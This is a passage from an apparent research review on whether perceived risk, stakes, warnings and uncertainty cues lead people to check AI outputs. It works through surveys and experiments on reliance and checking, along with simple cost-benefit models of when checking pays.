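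Alhur and Alnasser did not measure perceived risk, so their survey cannot show whether people with a high load also saw less risk in the advice. Most participants were men, and most were university graduates. The researchers recruited them online through social media, academic networks and mailing lists.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring perceived risk in particular situations. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, they asked 319 office and other knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe three real tasks each. For every task, participants rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. They also said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

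Participants were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. High confidence that an AI can do a task roughly corresponds to a low perceived chance of error, the *p* in the checking rule, so this is some of the best survey evidence that people scrutinize AI less when they think an error is unlikely. Less scrutiny is the right response if the AI does the task well, and the survey did not test the outputs, so it does not show that participants were careless.

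In this survey, critical thinking included activities such as setting a goal or rewriting a prompt, as well as verification. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing an output with outside sources, and 23 described checking sources that the AI had cited. Others may have checked without mentioning it, so these counts are not rates of checking. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, also interpret the survey as suggesting that people review outputs less critically when they see a task as low-stakes and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher.

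All three surveys that measured people's confidence in their own abilities found that confident people reported more scrutiny. None tested whether these people caught more errors, so they may be better at checking or may only think they are.

### How many people rely on AI unchecked

The largest survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). Of these, 54% were wary of trusting AI. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

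The 66% includes everyone who had ever relied on AI output without evaluating it. Of the employees who used AI, 34% said they never did this, 24% said they rarely did, and 42% said they did so sometimes or more often. The 42% is a share of people, not of outputs. An employee who uses AI 20 times a day and skips the check on a few trivial requests could truthfully answer "sometimes".

The 54% describes the public, while the 66% describes employees who use AI, who may well trust it more. The two figures therefore can't be combined to show that people rely on a technology they distrust. Even if both described the same group, we could conclude only that at least 20% of it was both wary and sometimes uncritical (54 + 66 − 100).

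Only 30% of Australians believed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, the lowest share in any country, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) report in their Australian results that 57% had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy. That is still a majority, but it is 9 points below the global figure, as one would expect if perceived risk makes people more careful. Australia also differs from the average country in many other ways, including wealth, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of perceived risk.

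Trust and use can also move in opposite directions. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, employees' average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 by 2024, while more of them used it. The researchers suggest that employees had encountered hallucinations and other errors and adjusted their expectations. The comparison uses averages, so it cannot show whether the employees who lost trust were the ones who began to check AI outputs.

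Pressure at work may be another reason people skip checks. Employees who felt more strain reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), so the answers concern much weaker models than those people use now, two years later.

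### Why reported checking may mislead

The students in China and the adults in Saudi Arabia reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they do. Experiments on other hazards have changed intentions more than behavior. People's intentions can also be inconsistent. In the Saudi survey, 86.5% agreed that they would check AI health advice with another reliable source before acting, but 43.8% agreed that they would rely on it without consulting other sources if it sounds correct, so at least 30% agreed with both statements. They may have pictured a serious illness for the first statement and a minor complaint for the second.

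Survey respondents can also mean different things by "checking". In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (Alzghaibi, 2026), about 55% of 475 surveyed Saudi patients with diabetes or high blood pressure agreed that they use a chatbot to verify health information they find online. Some people who say they check a chatbot's answers may therefore mean that they ask another chatbot, which could repeat the first one's error.

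Another problem is that the same person answers the questions about risk and about checking in one sitting. Suppose that a share *m* of the variance in both sets of answers comes from a shared response style, such as a wish to seem careful. If people's real perceptions and intentions correlate at *r*, the questionnaire will show a correlation of

$$m + (1-m)\,r$$

If *m* is 0.2, a real correlation of 0.24 would appear as 0.39, the figure for severity and intention among the Chinese students. Du tested for this problem and found that no single factor explained at least half of the variance in all the answers. But that test would not detect a response style that explained only a fifth. A habit of agreeing with everything can't be the whole explanation, because students who agreed that checking is too much trouble had a weaker intention to check. A wish to seem careful could still be part of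 it, since it would lead students to agree that errors are serious and to deny that checking is too much trouble.

People may also exaggerate how careful they are. Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may have under-reported complacent use even though the survey was anonymous. If worried and unworried people exaggerate equally, the estimate of how many people check is too high, but the comparison between the two groups may still be roughly right. The comparison is misleading if worried people exaggerate more. Suppose 15 of 50 worried users and 15 of 50 unworried users really check. If another 14 worried users and 7 unworried users falsely say they check, the survey will show rates of 58% and 44%, even though the two groups check equally often.

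Even if respondents answer accurately, these surveys can't show whether perceived risk affects checking or checking affects perceived risk. Taking a precaution can make people feel safer, which hides some of the effect of perceived risk. But checking AI can also make it seem riskier, because a user who checks often will find more errors. That would produce a positive correlation even if perceived risk had no effect on checking.

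Du's statements about vulnerability also don't specify whether students should account for their own checking. A student who checks everything could reasonably agree that they may come across inaccurate AI content but disagree that they may mistakenly trust it, and would then get a score near the middle.

A better study would ask people about risk, record their checks over the following weeks, and then ask about risk again. This would show whether worried people go on to check more and whether finding errors makes people more worried. Researchers could also compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, which would remove the effect of any response style that stays the same. None of the surveys described here did this. Du recommends both following students over time and measuring what they actually verify. In a related field, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI,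 Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found that evidence from real settings and over long periods remains limited.

Linking a survey to a log of people's computer use would solve the problem of exaggeration but would miss checks made away from the screen. A log could record that the parent opened a medical website after getting the answer of 15 ml, but not that the parent read the leaflet in the box. Researchers would still have to ask about those checks, ideally on the same day and about one particular answer.

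## Experiments that raise the cost of an error

Unlike surveys, experiments can show what makes people check AI outputs, because the researchers decide who faces a serious error and when. They raise the loss *L* in the checking rule and try to keep the chance of error *p* unchanged. People who sensibly weigh effort against risk should therefore check more as *L* rises, at least until ignoring the AI becomes the better choice.

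Researchers can't put participants in real danger, so they simulate danger, offer modest sums of money or ask people to imagine serious consequences. In some of these experiments, higher stakes made people more careful. In others, people followed wrong advice more often, or turned down an algorithm they knew was better than the alternative.

### Danger in a simulator

Researchers in Berlin built a virtual-reality task around the fear of heights. Their 65 participants played operators at a transmitter on another planet. In each trial, they walked out over a ramp to restart a frozen device. Some atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp, so participants first had to diagnose the atmosphere and apply the right protective coating. If they chose wrongly, the ramp began to crack, and they fell unless they got back quickly. Every participant worked with the ramp at half a meter and at 70 meters above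 the ground, in alternating blocks of four trials.

An automated aid gave 34 participants a full diagnosis and named the ingredients of the coating. For the other 31, it only narrowed down the possibilities, so they still had to read some instruments themselves. The researchers told participants that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify it, and recorded what share of the necessary instrument readings each person took.

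Participants with the full diagnosis checked more at 70 meters than at half a meter, and took about four seconds longer per trial (42.6 against 38.7). Those with the partial aid checked about equally at both heights, since they could not finish the task without checking. The full-diagnosis group still checked less than the partial-aid group at 70 meters, but the gap was smaller than at half a meter. Participants said that the high ramp felt riskier, but they trusted the aid equally at both heights, so measuring only trust would have missed the effect of height on checking.

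Participants rated the ramp as less risky after their last block at each height than after their first, and the drop was larger at 70 meters. The full-diagnosis group also checked less as the experiment went on, especially near the ground. They may have got used to the height or learned that the aid was always right, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Checking fell less at 70 meters even though perceived risk fell more there, which suggests that checking did not simply follow perceived risk. But risk ratings near the ground started so low that they had little room to fall.

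The aid never made a mistake, so there were no errors for the extra checks to catch, and participants diagnosed the atmosphere about equally well at both heights. The experiment is good evidence that danger makes people more willing to check, but it could not test whether the extra checking improves their decisions.

Drivers also became more careful in a riskier simulation. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a highway. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. On the first drive, the weather was sunny and the car drove smoothly. On the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half of their pay depended on how well they drove.

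In the second drive, average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, and the average number of manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Drivers spent 27% of the time looking at the tablet, down from 42%. Higher stakes were only part of the cause of these large effects. A car that drifts toward the next lane looks more likely to crash, so the second drive raised the apparent *p* as well as *L*. That drive had four swerves, and taking over at half of them would account for the whole increase in takeovers. The swerves may also explain why trust fell here but not in Berlin, where participants saw the same flawless aid at both heights.

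Everyone did the calm drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order made their result less likely, because people usually trust automation more the longer they use it. The point about trust is fair, but drivers may also have looked at the tablet less in the second drive because they were tired of the videos.

Older experiments on risk and automation conflict. In 2010, Perkins and colleagues found that people relied less on an automated route planner when the route was more hazardous. In 2012, Lyons and Stokes found that people choosing a route for a military convoy relied more on an automated map and less on a human adviser when the risk of attack was higher. But the adviser gave no reasons and, when the risk was high, always contradicted the record of past attacks. In 2016, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn gave 126 students a similar task (*In Automation We Trust?*). Students who perceived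 more risk trusted the human adviser more, but perceived risk was unrelated to trust in the map. This result is only correlational, because the researchers asked students how much risk they perceived and did not vary it.

### An imaginary disease and a real bonus

The parent with the ibuprofen syrup has to judge advice, which may be harder than reading an instrument or watching a road. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people online to diagnose a made-up bone disease from X-rays of imaginary creatures built out of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants judged 40 X-rays alone, then judged them again with recommendations from an AI that was wrong about 12 of them.

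The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and could earn a 1.50-pound bonus. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen and could earn 4.50 pounds. Johnson expected the high-stakes group to examine the AI's advice more critically. With the AI's help, that group took longer over each X-ray, but it followed wrong advice more often and was no more accurate overall.

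When participants first judged an X-ray correctly and then received wrong advice from the AI, the typical participant kept the right answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, the typical participant switched to the right answer 61% of the time in the low-stakes group and 67% in the high-stakes group. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both suggest that the high-stakes group followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

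This result is odd because the bonus rules gave the high-stakes group the stronger reason to look for the AI's mistakes. The lower bonus began to shrink below 75% accuracy and disappeared at 60%, while the higher one began to shrink below 90% and disappeared at 75%. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 70% of the time, enough to earn about two thirds of the lower bonus but none of the higher one.

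Johnson also concludes that, under high stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought. The published estimates support only a weaker claim, that extra time went with better resistance to wrong advice when stakes were low and made practically no difference when they were high. In the low-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer when given wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09). The odds ratio for the high-stakes group was 0.32 times that, or 0.99.

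The sample was small, and the difference in overreliance between the groups was barely significant. It is also unclear whether the high-stakes group felt that more was at stake, because both groups rated the importance of the task at a median of 5 out of 5. The framing may not have raised the perceived stakes, or it may have raised them beyond what a scale that stopped at 5 could measure.

### Ten cents an answer

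Johnson's participants had to commit to a diagnosis, but a chatbot user can also decide not to act on an uncertain answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could decline to answer any of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some of them had access to an AI model that the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong.

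In the first two experiments, which had no stakes, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could ask the AI declined only 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added money for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, a reminder of these rules appeared with every question. The answers of its 843 participants divided as follows, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

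| Study 3 | Right | "Don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, stakes | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, no stakes | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI, stakes | 16% | 8% | 76% |

People with access to AI were more careful when money was at stake. They asked for its advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't. They also declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But the stakes had a small effect compared with access to the AI. On these figures, someone playing for money would lose an average of 36 cents over six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it.

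In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so participants couldn't avoid it by choosing not to ask. Among people who saw the advice, stakes still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and the share of "don't know" answers from 1% to 7%. People must therefore have rejected some of the advice they saw. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. If many had done so for the money, accuracy should also have improved among people without AI, but it didn't in Studies 3 and 4.

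The researchers had predicted that stakes would encourage "don't know" answers less when AI was available. They found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. People responded to the stakes about as much with AI as without it, but with AI they were far less cautious to begin with.

Their confidence may explain why they stayed so close to that level. Under these payment rules, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. In Study 2, people with both AI and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, though only 17% of their answers were right. If we read the ratings as rough probabilities, answering seemed worthwhile to them. A penalty for errors gives people little reason to hold back if they don't think they are making one. In terms of the checking rule, these participants greatly underestimated *p*.

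### Incentives with feedback, and time pressure

Money had a larger effect when it came with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), participants solved reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right about some puzzles and wrong about others. In the third experiment, with 450 people, participants in one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a 20-dollar lottery for each right answer. They also learned after each puzzle whether they had answered correctly. The control group got neither bonuses nor feedback.

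Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with incentives and feedback rejected its wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92% vs. 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more wary. Accuracy on puzzles with the chatbot available rose from 50% to 63%.

We can't tell how much of this came from the money. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, changed people's reliance through feedback alone. Their participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for a right or a wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong 21%. Without feedback, the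 figures were 38% and 48%, so people no longer relied more on the chatbot with the better record. Feedback could therefore account for much of what Shaw and Nave found, and the money may have added some effort.

Participants also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, a rough measure of how well they reasoned on their own. Accuracy on it was 42% in the control group and 64% in the group given incentives and feedback. When the chatbot was available but wrong, accuracy was 31% in the control group and 46% in the motivated group. Incentives and feedback thus helped people reason better, but a wrong chatbot still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the control group.

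High-stakes decisions often have to be made quickly, and people might defer to an AI because they have no time to think. In another experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave half of the participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest no time limit. They expected the limit to make people rely on the chatbot more, but participants with the limit consulted it on 50% of puzzles, against 54% for those without. They followed its wrong advice about as often (72% against 75%) and its right advice less often (67% against 80%), perhaps partly because some ran out of time. The time limit lowered accuracy by about 13 points when the chatbot was available and by 14 when it wasn't.

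The timing of AI advice may affect reliance more than time pressure does. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people who saw an AI's recommendation before giving their own answer were faster and overrelied on it more than people who answered before seeing it. This was true with and without a timer on the screen. A parent who works out a dose before asking a chatbot may be better placed to notice a wrong answer, whether or not they are in a hurry.

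### Rejecting the better algorithm

Higher stakes can also lead people to reject AI that they should follow. Filiz, Judek and colleagues tested this in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023) with 143 students in Germany. Each student played a businessperson who chose either an algorithm with a 70% chance of success or a human expert with a 60% chance to carry out a service. Success earned the student 4 euros, so choosing the expert cost 40 cents on average. The researchers told the students the odds and used a draw from a pack of cards to decide whether the service succeeded.

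Filiz and colleagues asked students to choose whether an algorithm or a human should perform a service, and varied only the service. For some students it was driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files. For others it was matching people on a dating site, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. The researchers expected people to think harder when lives or freedom were at stake, and so to choose the algorithm more often. Instead, 49% of students rejected it in the three grave scenarios and 29% in the three trivial ones. The researchers called this a "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people avoid the better option most often where failure does the most harm.

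However, the scenarios differed in more than gravity. Computers already make weather forecasts, while most people have never ridden in a self-driving car, so students may not have believed that the same 70% applied to both. Students also rated choosing recipes at 7.9 out of 10 for gravity, not far below criminal case files at 8.7, which suggests that not all of them saw it as trivial.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, varied only the severity of an error. All 150 students chose whether a company should base a decision on the advice of a management consultant, who was right 60% of the time, or of a computer program, which was right 70% of the time. For half of the students, a bad decision would barely reduce the company's profits, while for the other half it could destroy the company. In the low-severity group, 17%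 chose the consultant, compared with 31% in the high-severity group, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

The researchers point to a much stronger effect among business students, 12% of whom chose the consultant when little was at stake and 36% when a lot was. But the same figures imply the opposite effect among the other 51 students: 7 of 23 (30%) chose the consultant when little was at stake and 6 of 28 (21%) when a lot was. These numbers are too small to establish a reversal, but they are a reason not to treat the business students' result as the more reliable one. The second experiment makes it likely that severity itself leads some people to choose a human, though probably fewer than the first experiment suggested.

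Neither experiment let participants use the algorithm while keeping control over the outcome. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent for five tasks and rated how much they trusted it and how much they wanted to approve its actions. They wanted to approve its actions far more in an email task, where a mistake could be irreversible, than in any other, and least when the agent only made a recommendation, which they could ignore. The sample is tiny and the tasks differed in other ways, but the result suggests that some people who reject an algorithm in a serious situation might accept it if they could stop it before it acted.

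### Why the results differ

The table compares the effects of higher stakes in each experiment. In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, accuracy means the average chance of success given the students' choices.

| Experiment | Effort | Checking | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual height, full diagnosis | About 4 seconds more per trial | Rose | Fell, in that people used fewer diagnoses unchecked | No clear change; the aid never erred |
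| Ebinger and colleagues | Less time on the tablet (42% to 27%) | Rose, as drivers watched the road more | Fell; takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 | Not reported |
| Johnson | Longer decisions | Not measured | Rose when the AI was wrong | No clear change |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3, with AI | Not measured | Not recorded | Fell; requests dropped from 5.27 to 4.53 of 6 | Rose from 11% to 16% |
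| Shaw and Nave, with feedback | Not measured | Not recorded | Fell for wrong advice (80% to 58%), rose slightly for right advice (88% to 92%) | Rose from 50% to 63% |
| Filiz and colleagues, six scenarios | Not measured | Impossible | Fell; rejection rose from 29% to 49% | Fell slightly (67% to 65%) |
| Filiz and colleagues, one company | Not measured | Impossible | Fell; rejection rose from 17% to 31% | Fell slightly (68% to 67%) |

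Reliance fell in most of the experiments, but the drop was good in some and bad in others. No experiment varied both the stakes and a possible cause of these differences, so we can only compare explanations by how well they fit the results.

The best explanation is that the effect of stakes depends on whether people can check. Participants in Berlin could confirm a diagnosis by reading a few instruments, and drivers could look up at the road. Both groups responded to danger by checking. People can also check a puzzle by working through it again. The X-rays were harder to check because participants could only look at the same picture for longer and remain unsure. The students choosing between an expert and an algorithm could check nothing, so they could be careful only in which one they chose.

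The checking rule predicts this pattern because it multiplies the loss by *q*, the chance that a check catches the error. Doubling the parent's loss from 500 to 1,000 euros raises the value of calling the pharmacist by 20 euros, but raises the value of asking the chatbot whether it is sure by only 5. Still, being able to check is not enough. In the experiment by Artemenko and colleagues, money did not make people check health claims harder, perhaps because finding and judging evidence is much more work than reading a dial.

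Self-doubt is another possible explanation, and a simple model helps to test it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and the person with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>, accepting the AI's answer pays when

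$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a person values the effort of working out an answer at 10 cents. If a right answer is worth 50 cents more than a wrong one, the person should accept the AI's answer even if the AI is up to 20 percentage points less accurate than they are. If a right answer is worth 5 dollars more, the margin shrinks to 2 points. Higher stakes therefore reduce reliance that comes from saving effort, but not reliance among people who believe the AI is more accurate than they are, since they should accept its answer at any stakes.

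But the model predicts that higher stakes increase reliance, as Johnson found, only if high stakes also make people doubt their own judgment, or if people like solving the problem themselves when little depends on it. Johnson suggests that participants under pressure found it hard to validate their own judgments, but did not measure their confidence. In the only direct measurement, Study 2 by Marcoccia and colleagues, higher stakes instead raised the confidence of people without AI from 29.6 to 37.7 out of 100. Self-doubt could still explain Johnson's result, because a target of 90% accuracy on difficult X-rays may unsettle people even if a 10-cent question about a film does not.

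People may rely on AI to save effort, so Holstein and colleagues tested whether paying them to think for themselves would reduce that reliance. Their 180 participants classified distorted images with an AI's help. The researchers kept the maximum pay the same but moved part of it into a bonus for solving images correctly without accepting the AI's answer. With a bonus available on every image, participants accepted the AI's answer for 13% of images, against 51% under the ordinary scheme, but their accuracy was about the same (63% against 64%). Many got around the rules by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. This happened in 45% of cases, against 17% under the ordinary scheme.

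Participants offered a more targeted bonus, which applied only when the AI's confidence was low, accepted 20% of its answers overall and were 65% accurate. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain in accuracy as significant, but chance could easily produce a difference that small with 60 people in each group. The gain was larger, about 7 points, on images that people usually classify better than the AI. In one group, reliance fell by three quarters without any benefit to accuracy, which suggests that interventions shouldn't be judged by how much they reduce reliance.

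The shared-responsibility explanation is harder to test. Johnson suggests that people may follow an AI when the consequences are serious because they can then share the blame for a mistake. That seems plausible for someone diagnosing a deadly disease, but students facing grave consequences turned away from the algorithm in both experiments by Filiz and colleagues. The two results are consistent if people want to share responsibility with another person and settle for an AI when nobody else is available, but with that addition the explanation could account for almost any choice. Its one clear prediction is that people who know they will answer personally for an error will defer less. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research on automation in which accountability for accuracy had that effect. None of the experiments in the table measured how responsible participants felt.

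The size of the stakes alone explains little. Marcoccia and colleagues changed people's behavior with 10 cents per question, while Johnson offered a bonus of several pounds and found more overreliance. How often people think about the stakes may matter as much. In Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2, which explained the payment rules only once, stakes cut requests for advice by 0.50 and barely changed "don't know" answers among people with AI. In Study 3, which showed a reminder with every question, requests fell by 0.74 and "don't know" answers rose by 6 points. Study 3 also stopped asking people how confident they were, so the reminders may not explain the whole difference.

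The value of a single decision also depends on how the bonus is paid out. Johnson's high-stakes group earned 75 pence for each additional correct X-ray between 75% and 90% accuracy, or from 30 to 36 of the 40 X-rays. The low-stakes group earned 25 pence for each one between 60% and 75%. A participant who expected to get fewer than 30 X-rays right therefore had nothing to gain from one more correct answer in the high-stakes group, but would still have had something to gain in the low-stakes group. The larger bonus may have given participants who found the task hard less reason to catch the AI's mistakes.

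## Experiments that change how likely an error seems

Higher stakes did little to restrain people who were confident in an AI's wrong answers about films. Researchers have also tried to change people's estimate of *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong, without changing the stakes. They have used warnings, displays of the AI's uncertainty, links and search results, and have let people discover that the AI makes mistakes.

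### A warning on every answer

Many chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes. Kıyak and colleagues tested ChatGPT's notice in a randomized trial with medical students who used the chatbot to work out diagnoses. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not significantly change how far students followed the chatbot's advice.

Perhaps the students learned nothing new from the notice. In the US survey from May 2025, 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Regular users may also pay less attention to a warning, as did the people who had pressed the risky button 50 times without harm before anyone warned them.

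Another weakness of a general warning is that it applies equally to every answer, so the parent doesn't learn which ones to doubt. If the warning raises the parent's estimate of the chance of an error above 2.5%, the point at which calling the pharmacist is worthwhile, the parent calls about every answer, right or wrong. If the estimate stays below that, the warning changes nothing.

In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), Knor, Reiss and colleagues compared the effect of warnings with the effect of the answer itself. They showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. They used a conjoint experiment, randomly varying the disclaimers, the cited sources, the topic and whether the content was true, to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

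Neither disclaimers nor sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, but the answer's content affected that choice. People were more likely to verify an answer if they already doubted it. The researchers had not assigned the doubt, so it may have led people to verify or only accompanied that choice. Highly credible sources made people less likely to verify, regardless of how much they trusted those sources. Participants only said whether they intended to verify, which takes less effort than actually checking.

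Some warnings make people more skeptical of AI without protecting them from particular errors. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also discuss, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and on estimating numbers from images. They tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

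Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Some warnings do work. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier experiment of their own in which a warning helped people distinguish hallucinations from genuine answers. Those participants were already rating answers for accuracy, so the warning fitted their task, whereas a medical student trying to reach a diagnosis or a parent trying to get back to bed has a different goal.

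### Wrong advice about heartburn and chest pain

People might doubt an answer more when its subject is dangerous, even without a warning. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about five health problems. For each problem, two answers were accurate and one was inaccurate, by the researchers' own assessment. Participants responded to the inaccurate ones as follows:

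| Inaccurate advice about | Wording | Disclaimer | Judged inaccurate | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | Yes | 76.5% | 11.3% |
| High fever in a child | Confident | No | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Rash | Confident | No | 58.3% | 21.7% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | No | 41.7% | 27.0% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | No | 41.7% | 35.7% |

Denecke and Gabarron suggest that false reassurance is easier to detect for chest pain and childhood fever, which people know to be dangerous, than for rashes and heartburn, which seem more ambiguous. The result for fever fits this explanation, but the results for chest pain and heartburn contradict it. Participants rejected the bad advice about heartburn most often and the bad advice about chest pain and headache least often.

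Differences between the answers could explain the pattern at least as well. The two answers that people rejected least were the only two with tentative wording. For example, the chatbot told the user with the headache that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration, which sounds reasonable. But it told the user with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, a sweeping claim that is easy to doubt. Everyone also saw the answers in the same order, with heartburn and fever last, so participants had already read three pieces of bad advice and may have become more suspicious.

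The study cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not test every combination of accuracy, wording and disclaimer. The situations were also hypothetical, so participants only reported what they would do.

The danger of chest pain may have had more influence on the wish for a second opinion. Only 41.7% of participants judged the chest pain advice inaccurate, but 87.8% said they would seek a second opinion after reading it. So at least 46% would have checked advice they had not judged wrong, which is sensible when a mistake could be fatal. A similar share (88.7%) wanted a second opinion on the heartburn advice, which carried a disclaimer, presumably because most people thought the advice was wrong. The disclaimer probably mattered little, since an accurate answer about a rash also had one and only 50.4% wanted a second opinion on it.

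Participants' impressions of the chatbot's confidence followed its accuracy more closely than its wording. On a seven-point scale, they rated its confidence on average at about 4.0 when it gave inaccurate answers in confident wording, and between 4.9 and 5.7 when it gave accurate answers in tentative wording. People may have judged both accuracy and confidence from one overall impression, as in the affect heuristic. If so, cautious wording is an unreliable way to tell users that an answer may be wrong.

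### Cues about particular answers

A cue helps people find errors only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the situations in which an AI tended to fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this made people better at detecting errors and at choosing when to rely on the AI, in three domains. The parent, for example, might read that a chatbot often confuses syrups of different strengths. The parent would then have a reason to read the label on the bottle, but no new reason to doubt an answer about bedtimes.

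Wording can also help if it reflects the chance of error. Blanchard and colleagues note that in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, matching explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the models' accuracy. The exact phrase may matter too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more effectively than a more impersonal statement of uncertainty.

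The value of a cue depends on two rates. Suppose the AI is wrong a fraction *p* of the time, and the cue flags a share *s* of wrong answers and a share *t* of right ones. The chance that an answer is wrong is then

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)t} \ \text{ if flagged, and } \ \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-t)} \ \text{ if not}$$

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the cue flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. A flagged answer then has a 24% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a 2.3% chance, just below the break-even point of 2.5%. The parent should therefore call only about flagged answers, which are one in eight. If we ignore false alarms from the call itself, the calls and remaining errors cost an average of 14.25 euros per answer, compared with 15 euros for calling every time and 25 euros for never calling. Someone who checks less because of a good cue may therefore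 be making better decisions.

Checking less is a mistake when the cue is poor. If the cue flags only 20% of wrong answers, an unflagged answer still has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, so the parent should keep calling about every answer. A parent who called only about flagged answers would lose about 22 euros per answer, compared with 15 when calling about every answer.

### When a cue takes the place of a check

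Villavicencio and colleagues observed both effects. Their 192 participants in the United States answered eight difficult medical questions using AI answers that the researchers had prepared, half of which were wrong. The researchers logged whether participants opened links in the answers or searched the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw it as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

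People who saw scores for each reasoning step checked less than those who saw no uncertainty information. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One explained that the AI had already summarized the key information. Yet their average confidence in their own answers was lower (3.96 compared with 4.25 on a five-point scale).

People who saw uncertainty scores searched the web for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, but only 16% of those it got right. People without this information did not search significantly more when the AI was wrong. The scores seem to have reduced searches mainly on questions the AI got right.

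Even so, accuracy was no higher with scores for each step (64.6%) than without any uncertainty information (65.7%). The AI had produced the scores itself, and language models of that generation often gave wrong answers high confidence scores, so the scores may have been too unreliable to replace a check. The questions were also hard to check. One participant who reported verifying carefully through web searches still got half of them wrong.

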